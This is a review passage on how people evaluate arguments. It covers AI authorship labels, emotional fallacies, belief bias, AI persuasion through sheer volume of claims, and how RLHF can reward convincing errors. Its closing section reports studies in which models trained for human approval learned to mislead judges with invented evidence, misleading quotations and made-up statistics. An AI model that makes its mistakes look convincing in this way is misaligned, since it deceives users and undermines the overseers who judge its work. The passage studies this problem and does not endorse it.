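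The two groups with a human as the main author may have read less carefully. They finished about three minutes sooner on average, though that is only six seconds per comment. They also reported more trust in the commenter, but the researchers measured trust after the ratings. Participants who had noticed more fallacies would have trusted the commenter less, so trust may be a result of the ratings rather than their cause.

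Ratings of fallacious comments did not differ significantly between the AI label and no label. The human labels therefore seem to have made readers less careful, rather than the AI label making them more careful. On this evidence, requiring labels on AI-written text would not help readers catch fallacies, and labelling human writing could make them worse at it.

The accurate label, "Human with AI assistance", was one of the two that made participants worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Participants took it to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and took "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. When they ranked the five options by preference, 461 of the 505 put having no label last, although the group that saw no label had been best at telling the arguments apart.

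This is a very large effect for one line about authorship, and it needs replicating. The comments were also short, and half of them were fallacious, a mix few people encounter when reading news comments.

### Which fallacies people miss

Participants were most lenient towards hasty generalisations, which draw a conclusion from too few cases, and false dilemmas, which offer two options when there are more. They gave lower ratings to slippery slopes and to appeals to the majority, which treat a belief's popularity as proof that it is true. Some of this leniency may be reasonable, because the linguists who checked this collection of comments showed low agreement on which ones were hasty generalisations.

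Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. On a 5-point scale, it averaged 3.86 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for the others. Those who believed a person had written the comments were about as confident as everyone else, though they were much worse at the task.

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels hardly affected the models' ratings, and the researchers conclude that label bias is mainly a human weakness. But a judge can ignore labels and still be poor at judging. In the main analysis, the gap between fallacy-free and fallacious comments was at most 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.78 for Claude, well below the 1.47 of people who saw no label. Gemini's was at most 1.34. (Simple averages in the paper's appendix give all three models larger gaps, and on those figures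 Gemini does better than people.)

The models also had different blind spots from people. They were most lenient towards appeals to tradition and appeals to nature, which treat whatever is natural as good. A person and a model checking the same text might therefore catch more fallacies together than either would alone, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Adding emotion to a bad argument

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional language hides fallacies. They took 200 fallacious arguments from educational websites and had four language models write 800 emotional versions, instructing them to keep the reasoning the same. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. An emotional version added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room.

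Three people read each argument, labelled it with one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was. Readers labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious and about 86% of the emotional ones, a relative drop of 5.5%.

Emotion had a bigger effect on whether readers could name the fallacy. Chen and colleagues scored readers' answers using F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a set contains 40 circular arguments, and a reader labels 30 arguments as circular, 24 of them correctly. The reader's precision is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and their recall is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

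F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for circular arguments was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The average F1 across categories was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. The lowest score, 0.38, came when the model Qwen3-32B swapped in emotionally loaded words, such as "hate" for "don't like".

Every argument contained a fallacy, so the 91% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, and the experiment can't show whether emotion made readers worse at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones or only changed how readily they called an argument fallacious. Some rewrites may also have repaired or changed the fallacy. In an earlier check of 200 rewrites, judges found that 89% kept the original reasoning. Chen and colleagues then chose the models and techniques that did best, but if even one rewrite in twenty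 lost its fallacy, that could account for the whole fall in detection from 91% to 86%.

The emotional arguments were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, even though readers rated an argument about one standard deviation more convincing when they found no fallacy than when they found one. Emotion led them to miss a fallacy in only about 5% more cases, so the average should have risen by about 0.05 standard deviations, close to what Chen and colleagues observed.

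Readers also reported their feelings. They were best at naming fallacies when they felt enjoyment (an F1 of 0.53) and worst when they felt sadness (0.34) or fear (0.28), compared with 0.44 when they felt nothing in particular. Because the researchers couldn't assign feelings at random, the results don't show whether fear interfered with reasoning or whether readers felt afraid because they had already missed the fallacy.

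### Do AI labels make arguments less persuasive?

Readers seldom rate an argument's logic on a scale outside these experiments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured opinions instead. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

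The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and almost exactly the same as with no label. Neither difference was significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human labels ran from 2.9 points less support with the AI label to 0.8 points more, which rules out a large penalty for AI but not a small one. Older participants, though, responded less well to the AI label than to the human label, by about 3 points. Calling the AI an "expert" may have made it more persuasive, so a plainer or more sceptical label might have had more effect.

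Labels do seem to matter for pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That response is sensible because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it. But the quality of an argument that sets out its reasons depends on those reasons, not on who wrote it.

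### Arguing back

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people are more open to an opposing argument when they think it comes from AI. *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* reports their four experiments with 2,061 people. Participants read a message against their own position on an issue such as vaccination. Some believed a person had written it and others believed AI had, but the text was the same. Those who credited AI saw the source as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. There was only preliminary evidence that they also changed their minds more. Tormala points out in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) that the research doesn't address whether the information is accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

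People may also argue back less in conversation when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model argued against each participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own side, and changed their minds more.

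Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't bother to argue with an AI because they think its mind can't be changed. Since arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, those who argue less are easier to persuade. Three further results support this. The AI's advantage shrank when participants were told that it could be persuaded, and when they were given the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

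Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a similar advantage for AI and found the opposite. Their chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew it was an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those who thought it was human. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and removing doubters from only that group may have left it more trusting. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues on conspiracy theories in general, in which the label made no difference.

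### Judging the logic and changing one's mind

A label had a very large effect in Nahar's experiment and almost none in Gallegos's, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Gallegos and colleagues told the AI to argue from evidence and corrected its factual errors by hand, and Nahar's labels made no difference to good comments either. An experiment that uses only good messages can't show whether a label makes readers more tolerant of bad ones.

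Nahar's study and Tomaino's are harder to reconcile, since people were less critical in the first when they thought a person was writing, and in the second when they were dealing with an AI. But they may have been less critical in different ways. Someone who answers a case for morning exercise by saying that evening exercise relieves stress is defending their own position, not finding a flaw in the other person's reasoning. People can argue back like this against sound and unsound arguments alike. If they do it less with an AI, they may accept more of both, which would be a change in response bias and not in discrimination. Nahar's participants had less of a position to defend, because they were judging strangers' comments on fairly neutral subjects.

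People's ratings of an argument can also differ from how much it influences them, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring its effect. People in the AdviceAI study gave better ratings to advice that came with good reasons, but did not follow it significantly more than advice with none. Similarly, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments were labelled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference in how far opinions moved.

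Still, Chen's readers who saw no fallacy gave much higher convincingness ratings, which suggests that the two are connected. None of these experiments varied both the soundness of an argument and its stated author while measuring opinions before and after reading. It is therefore still unknown whether readers who believe that a person wrote a fallacious argument only rate its logic too generously or also come to believe its conclusion.

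## How far does prior agreement decide whether an argument seems good?

Readers usually have some opinion of a conclusion before they read an argument for it, and belief bias is the tendency to judge the argument by that opinion. In the quiz experiments, prior beliefs helped readers, because people resisted false answers when they already knew the right ones. But a reader who relies on prior beliefs will also accept bad arguments for things they believe and reject good arguments for things they don't.

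### Logic against belief

To separate logic from belief, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages about current affairs. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and say whether a conclusion followed from it. Here are two of the arguments, in slightly simpler words:

- **Valid:** No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.
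- **Invalid:** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is obviously true in both cases. But the premises of the second argument show only that some cigarettes, the cheap ones, are not addictive. Even if those premises are true, every addictive thing could still be a cigarette. By rearranging the terms, Evans and colleagues also wrote a valid and an invalid argument for the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive.

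The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of argument in three experiments. The last two rows give d′ calculated from those percentages.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 64 | 32 |
| Believable conclusion, valid | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Believable conclusion, invalid | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Unbelievable conclusion, valid | 46% | 62% | 53% |
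| Unbelievable conclusion, invalid | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| d′, believable conclusions | 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| d′, unbelievable conclusions | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.63 |

In the first experiment, when participants agreed with an argument's conclusion, its validity made no difference to whether they accepted it. The third experiment's stricter instructions told participants to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. They still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

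Half of the arguments were valid, so these figures also show what share of the arguments that participants accepted were valid. That share was 83% to 90% when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 50% to 58% when it was believable, little better than the 50% expected from accepting arguments at random.

In the second experiment, 48 participants also explained their reasoning aloud. Of the 25 who mentioned both premises of the valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, 24 accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't. Mentioning the premises was much less use against an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, which 13 of 17 such participants accepted. They may have checked that the conclusion was compatible with the premises and stopped there, without asking whether the premises required it. (Some of the explanations may also have been rationalisations of a decision already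 made.)

### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold?

Evans and colleagues suggested that people uncritically accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. If so, agreement makes people worse at telling valid from invalid arguments. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued instead that agreement mainly changes response bias, meaning that people can tell valid from invalid arguments just as well when they agree with the conclusion, but set a lower standard for accepting them.

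The d′ values in the table seem to favour Evans, since they are much higher for unbelievable conclusions in all three experiments. But d′ assumes that impressions of valid and invalid arguments have the same spread. Suppose instead that valid arguments vary about twice as much in how strong they seem, with a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.98, while invalid arguments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If participants accept arguments above 1.13 when the conclusion is unbelievable and above −0.41 when it is believable, they will produce all four percentages in Experiment 2 without any change in their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

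Both models fit perfectly because each uses four adjustable numbers to match four percentages. Yes-or-no answers from one experiment therefore can't settle the dispute, but confidence ratings can help. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, pooled 22 sets of such ratings from 993 people. On a scale comparable to d′, discrimination was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the evidence favoured no difference by about 7 to 1. The researchers confirmed this with a forced-choice experiment.

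That supports Dube, Rotello and Heit's conclusion, but not the idea that valid arguments vary twice as much as invalid ones, since Trippas and colleagues found the two spreads to be nearly equal. The 1983 figures may look so different partly because they combine everyone's responses. Trippas and colleagues show that combining a good reasoner's responses with a poor one's can make the spreads look unequal even when each person's are equal. The samples were also small. If one more of the 24 participants in the first experiment had accepted the valid argument for a believable conclusion, the d′ would have been 0.35 instead of 0.

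The overall average may also hide effects on reasoning. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not simple ones. It also affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability but not lower ability. Perhaps people who can find a subtle flaw look for it mainly when they dislike the conclusion, while people who can't find it do equally badly either way.

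The term "response bias" is open to dispute. A believable conclusion might lower the reader's threshold for accepting an argument, or it might make the whole argument seem stronger, and both would produce the same acceptance rates. In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to separate these explanations by showing 40 people only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments just seemed stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the groups would accept similar shares. The believable group accepted more, which they take as evidence for a change of threshold. But this assumes that people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they see. People with a fixed standard for how strong an argument must be would also accept more of the believable ones if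 those seemed stronger.

Under these explanations, readers accept unsound arguments more often when they agree with the conclusion, which is a problem for anyone who relies on readers to catch bad arguments. But the explanations call for different remedies. Training in logic might help readers who reason badly about claims they agree with, while readers who reason well enough but ask too little of such claims need a stricter standard.

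### Political arguments

People disagree about political claims, so researchers can show the same argument to people who accept its conclusion and people who reject it. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight claims on subjects such as abortion, gun control and private prisons. Participants then rated one 75-word argument for or against each claim, from 1 (extremely bad) to 6 (extremely good).

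Some of the arguments gave good evidence for their conclusion. Others were inconsistent, such as a case for legal abortion that included, halfway through, the objection that abortion treats human lives as disposable. A third kind relied on authority, for example by citing President Biden's support for abortion rights.

Participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. Ratings differed by about 1.95 points between the two ends of the seven-point belief scale. In an earlier study that Deans-Browne and colleagues describe, belief affected ratings about 2.5 times as much as quality did. Results were similar whether people reported their beliefs before or after judging the arguments.

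Whether agreement matters more than quality depends on which beliefs and arguments one compares. The 1.95-point difference is between people who find a claim extremely true and people who find it extremely false. Between people two steps either side of neutral, the difference would be about 1.3 points, slightly less than the gap between good arguments and appeals to authority. The quality gap would also be larger if the bad arguments were absurd and smaller if their flaws were subtle.

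Still, the flaws in this study's arguments were fairly plain, and strong agreement was enough to outweigh them. On these figures, a reader who found a claim extremely true would have rated an appeal to authority for it about half a point higher than a reader at the other extreme would have rated the good argument for it.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, found the same pattern with 112 people told to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Belief made a difference of 1.2 points across its full range, and quality made a difference of 0.68. The researchers suspected that readers who agree with an argument unconsciously add supporting points they already know, and should therefore later misremember those points as part of the text. In a surprise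 memory test, readers did this only for inconsistent arguments, and only slightly, so false memories of this kind can't explain most of the effect.

Both studies found that belief raised ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts, with no sign that it affected how well people told them apart. But the choice of measurement model matters here too. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann found no effect of belief on discrimination when they treated ratings as evenly spaced points on a scale. When they divided the same ratings into acceptances and rejections and used signal detection theory, discrimination increased with the strength of people's beliefs. That result is surprising if agreement makes people careless, and it shouldn't be given much weight until researchers settle which analysis is right.

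Other experiments have also varied agreement and quality separately. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite 1997 work by Stanovich and West in which eight philosophers confirmed the quality of short arguments. Readers' beliefs predicted their ratings better than the quality of the arguments did. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) gave readers arguments with either a relevant or an irrelevant premise. Readers could easily tell the two apart, but they still rated arguments as sounder when they believed the claim.

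Political disagreement can also make each side look like the better critic of the other. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) studied how liberals and conservatives judge the logic of political arguments. Gampa says in PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* that liberals were better at identifying flawed arguments for conservative beliefs, and conservatives were better at identifying flawed arguments for liberal ones. This result alone could reflect response bias, since a liberal who rejected every conservative argument would catch all the flawed ones.

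### Human and AI answers to moral dilemmas

People wrote the political arguments, and few researchers have tested belief bias with AI-written ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' beliefs before they read AI debates, but measured whether participants then chose the right answer, not whether they could tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

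*A moral Turing test* (2026), by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, shows how agreement can affect readers' guesses about who wrote an argument. The researchers, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family, which are now several generations old. Each answer gave a yes-or-no verdict and a reason. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, while others were "personal" dilemmas, like pushing a man off a footbridge, or "impersonal" ones, like diverting a trolley. About 150 other people guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, earning 5 cents for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reason.

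Participants correctly guessed whether an answer came from an AI or a person 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. In personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's, but less with the answers they believed came from an AI. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. Participants often preferred the AI's answer and thought a person had written it.

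Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. Alternatively, people may have disagreed with an answer first and then decided that a machine had written it. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, such as counting the lives saved, and may have expected an AI to reason that way. Someone appalled by the idea of pushing a man to his death might therefore attribute an argument for it to a machine. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they didn't control who participants believed had written each answer. Gallegos and colleagues assigned authorship labels at random and found that labelling a message as AI-written made little difference to how much it persuaded people.

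Participants may have preferred AI answers in personal dilemmas because they already agreed with the verdicts, rather than because the AI's reasons were better. The preference was clear only for the newer model, which endorsed sacrificing someone in those dilemmas less often than people did. If most participants also opposed the sacrifice, they would have agreed with that model more often whatever reasons it gave. This is hard to rule out because the researchers combined agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reason into one score. A better test would record each participant's own verdict first and then show sound and unsound reasons for both sides.

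### Is it irrational to doubt an argument because of its conclusion?

It is sometimes sensible for readers to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. A sound deductive argument always has a true conclusion, so an argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true. Someone who has considered everything, including the argument, and still gives the conclusion a 5% chance of being true must give the argument at most a 5% chance of being sound, even if they haven't found the mistake. For example, most people who see a proof that 1 equals 2 are right to reject it before they notice that one of the steps divides by zero.

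This defence applies to soundness but not validity, since even the argument about golden toasters is valid. The students in the 1983 experiments had to take the premises as true and say what followed, so it was a mistake to use what they knew about cigarettes.

With non-deductive arguments, an improbable conclusion can be a good reason to distrust the evidence. Suppose an AI cites a trial in which a treatment relieved migraines. The treatment is either a new drug, which the reader thinks has a 50% chance of working, or a magnetic bracelet, which the reader thinks has a 1% chance. Of the trials the AI cites, 80% are real and the rest are invented, always with favourable results. A real trial would have a favourable result 80% of the time if the treatment works and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

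By Bayes' rule, the reader should think there is a 63% chance that the drug trial is real and a 19% chance that the bracelet trial is. A reader can therefore fairly call the first citation credible and the second dubious, even if the two look identical.

A favourable trial result should count equally for a drug the reader finds plausible and a bracelet the reader strongly doubts. The reader would see such a result 84% of the time if the treatment works and 24% of the time if it doesn't, so the odds that it works should rise by a factor of 3.5 in either case. The reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 78% for the drug and from 1% to 3.4% for the bracelet.

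Now suppose the reader decides that the bracelet trial is probably fake because bracelets probably don't work, and weighs the trial using a 19% chance that it is real instead of 80%. The factor drops from 3.5 to 1.17, and the reader's confidence that the bracelet works rises only from 1% to 1.2%. The reader has counted the same evidence twice, because the 1% starting point already included everything they knew against bracelets.

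Counting a prior belief twice hardly matters with one trial, but the effect grows when a reader sees five favourable trials, cited by five writers whose honesty is unrelated. A reader who counts their prior belief once will end up 84% confident that the bracelet works, while one who counts it twice each time will still be at about 2%. More evidence of this quality is unlikely to change the second reader's mind in any reasonable time, even though they will feel that they considered every piece of it.

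The effect in the political studies may include both reasonable doubt and double counting. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked how well the evidence supported a conclusion, which is closer to asking for the factor of 3.5 than for the chance that the trial was real. That factor is the same for believers and sceptics, so belief in the conclusion alone doesn't justify rating the support differently, but different beliefs about the premises might. Someone who favours legal abortion may have read more about its safety, and so have better grounds to accept a premise about it. Participants rated their belief in the conclusions but not in the premises, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect was reasonable.

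A reader with limited time can reasonably check arguments for surprising claims more carefully, since those arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. But the reader is wrong to treat the arguments they didn't check as further support. If they looked for errors only in arguments they dislike, finding none in the others is very weak evidence that the others are sound.

People can also count the same evidence twice in favour of what they believe. Suppose someone comes to believe that a supplement improves memory because a chatbot described a trial to them. A week later they read another AI-written argument for the supplement, find it convincing because it fits what they now believe, and become more confident. If the second argument relies on the same trial, it gives them no new evidence.

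## Do length, fluency and training for approval hide mistakes?

A reader's own beliefs can make a bad argument look good, and so can length, a smooth style, a confident tone or a mass of facts. Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, which can encourage the models to write this way.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. They call this difference the discrimination gap, and they also found a calibration gap. A reader is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right. This is a different skill from discrimination, because GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, and a reader who gave every answer a 55% chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated without being able to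 tell right answers from wrong ones.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by how likely readers thought they were to be right, then compared the average estimate in each group with the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average estimate − share right|

In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be correct were off by about 29 percentage points on average (a calibration error of about 0.29), and were usually too high. The models' internal probabilities were much more accurate. However, the choice of questions may have made readers look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers spread the questions across the range of the models' confidence, which meant including many hard ones, so readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have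 overestimated them.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident when it came with none. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve, which measures how well they did this, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where 0.5 is guessing.

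Most of these readers knew too little about the subjects to check the reasoning. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Readers who can't check the reasoning may treat length as a sign of knowledge. Petty and Cacioppo reported in 1984 that students with little at stake agreed more with a message that contained more arguments, even if the arguments were weak. Steyvers and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative, even though the added text contained no new information.

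The second experiment also tested a possible remedy. Steyvers and colleagues had some explanations begin by saying that the model was sure of its answer, and others that it was somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the model's real confidence. Readers took these phrases into account. When the researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, both gaps were smaller.

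That result is useful, but it came from readers believing what the model wrote about its own confidence, which happened to be informative. They had not become better at judging explanations, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The remedy would also fail whenever a model was confidently wrong. Nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

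### More claims than a reader can check

Longer arguments usually contain more information, which is a better reason to change one's mind than length is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. For each conversation, they gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

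The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation and used an AI system with web search to rate their accuracy. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the instructions and models that produced the most claims tended to produce less accurate ones. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts raised the number of claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. If we round the counts to 10 and 25, a person would have read about twice as many true claims (16 instead of 8) and more than four times as many false ones (9 or 10 instead of 2).

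The false claims may not be why the arguments persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its arguments did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, it suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments by the same group that limited how much the AI could write. It analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters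 did.

Then 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

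| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |

The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so how much it said explains its lead over them but not the rest of its persuasive effect.

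In the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. False claims were about as closely associated as true ones with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false, so people apparently had almost no idea when they were being misinformed.

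These are correlations, and the researchers restricted speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Long, instant replies may leave people no time to think of objections. Under the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed with little thought should fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect had not faded faster in proportion to its original size, which counts somewhat against the idea that people had been too rushed to think. But so little was left of either effect that the comparison isn't very precise.

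In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that it is good news if models can only change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He is right that this is better than the alternatives. If people responded only to flattery or emotional appeals, accurate evidence would not persuade them.

However, responding to evidence helps people only if they can tell real evidence from false, and in these conversations they mostly couldn't. Even a list of only true claims can mislead if an advocate chose them. If an AI can find twenty true points for a policy and twenty against it, finding twenty in favour is no evidence for the policy. A reader would have to weigh what the points show, and few people can do that for 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

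### Smooth and confident writing

Fluency is how easy a text is to read and process, and it can affect belief even when it has nothing to do with the content. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true.

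Carrasco-Farre (2024) found in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* that AI-written arguments took more effort to read than human ones and persuaded people about as well. Language models rarely write a clumsy sentence, but they often use long sentences and abstract words, which can make grammatical text hard to read. Readers may even take this difficulty as a sign of expertise. The effect of fluency on judgments of AI arguments is uncertain, because none of the experiments described here changed how easily an AI's argument reads while keeping its reasoning the same.

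Writing can also look well reasoned without being easy to read. *AI Argues Differently* (2025) compares comments by people and by language models on an online forum where users invite others to change their views. The models' comments were closer to the textbook advice to give justifications, be openly respectful and keep a positive tone. But a model can do all of this as easily for a bad argument as for a good one.

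The evidence on confident wording is mixed. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am sure" raised readers' confidence a good deal, and in the quiz that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, emphatic words accounted for part of the AI's advantage. But in the 2026 debates the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, and adjusting for its wording didn't reduce its lead. Perhaps stated confidence matters most when readers have little else to judge by, as when they see "I am sure" next to the answer to a physics question they can't answer themselves. In a political conversation, they have dozens of claims to react to.

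### How approval can reward convincing mistakes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. The original model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. No step requires anyone to check whether an answer is true. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, the reward model will score such answers highly and the original model will produce more of them, even if nobody intended it.

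Suppose a model gets half of its questions right. Raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Training could raise the model's approval either by making it more accurate or by making its mistakes more convincing:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| More accurate | 60% | 30% | 66% |
| More convincing when wrong | 50% | 60% | 75% |

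In this invented case, making mistakes look better increases approval of the model's answers more than ten points of extra accuracy does. The incentive to do this is strongest on hard questions, where the model can't easily find the right answer but can always improve the presentation.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. The judges didn't know whether the work came from before or after the model's training, and they earned more for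 correct judgments.

The researchers tried two sources of approval for the question-answering model. One was general, based on choices users of the website Chatbot Arena made between pairs of AI answers. The other was specific to the task, based on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage.

| | Questions, general approval | Questions, task-specific approval | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
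| Change in approval by judges | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' errors, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. After training for task-specific approval, the judges were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

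The judges had become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more generous. If the models' accuracy had stayed exactly the same, these figures would imply that judges accepted correct programs about as often as before. The same would be true of correct answers from models trained for general approval, but judges would have accepted correct answers less often when the training was for task-specific approval. Judges got worse even though they used all the available time on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs.

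Wen and colleagues also looked at how training changed the model's mistakes. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which judges noticed. Afterwards, it defended the same option throughout and was better at inventing evidence, picking misleading quotations and hiding faulty claims about causes. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree.

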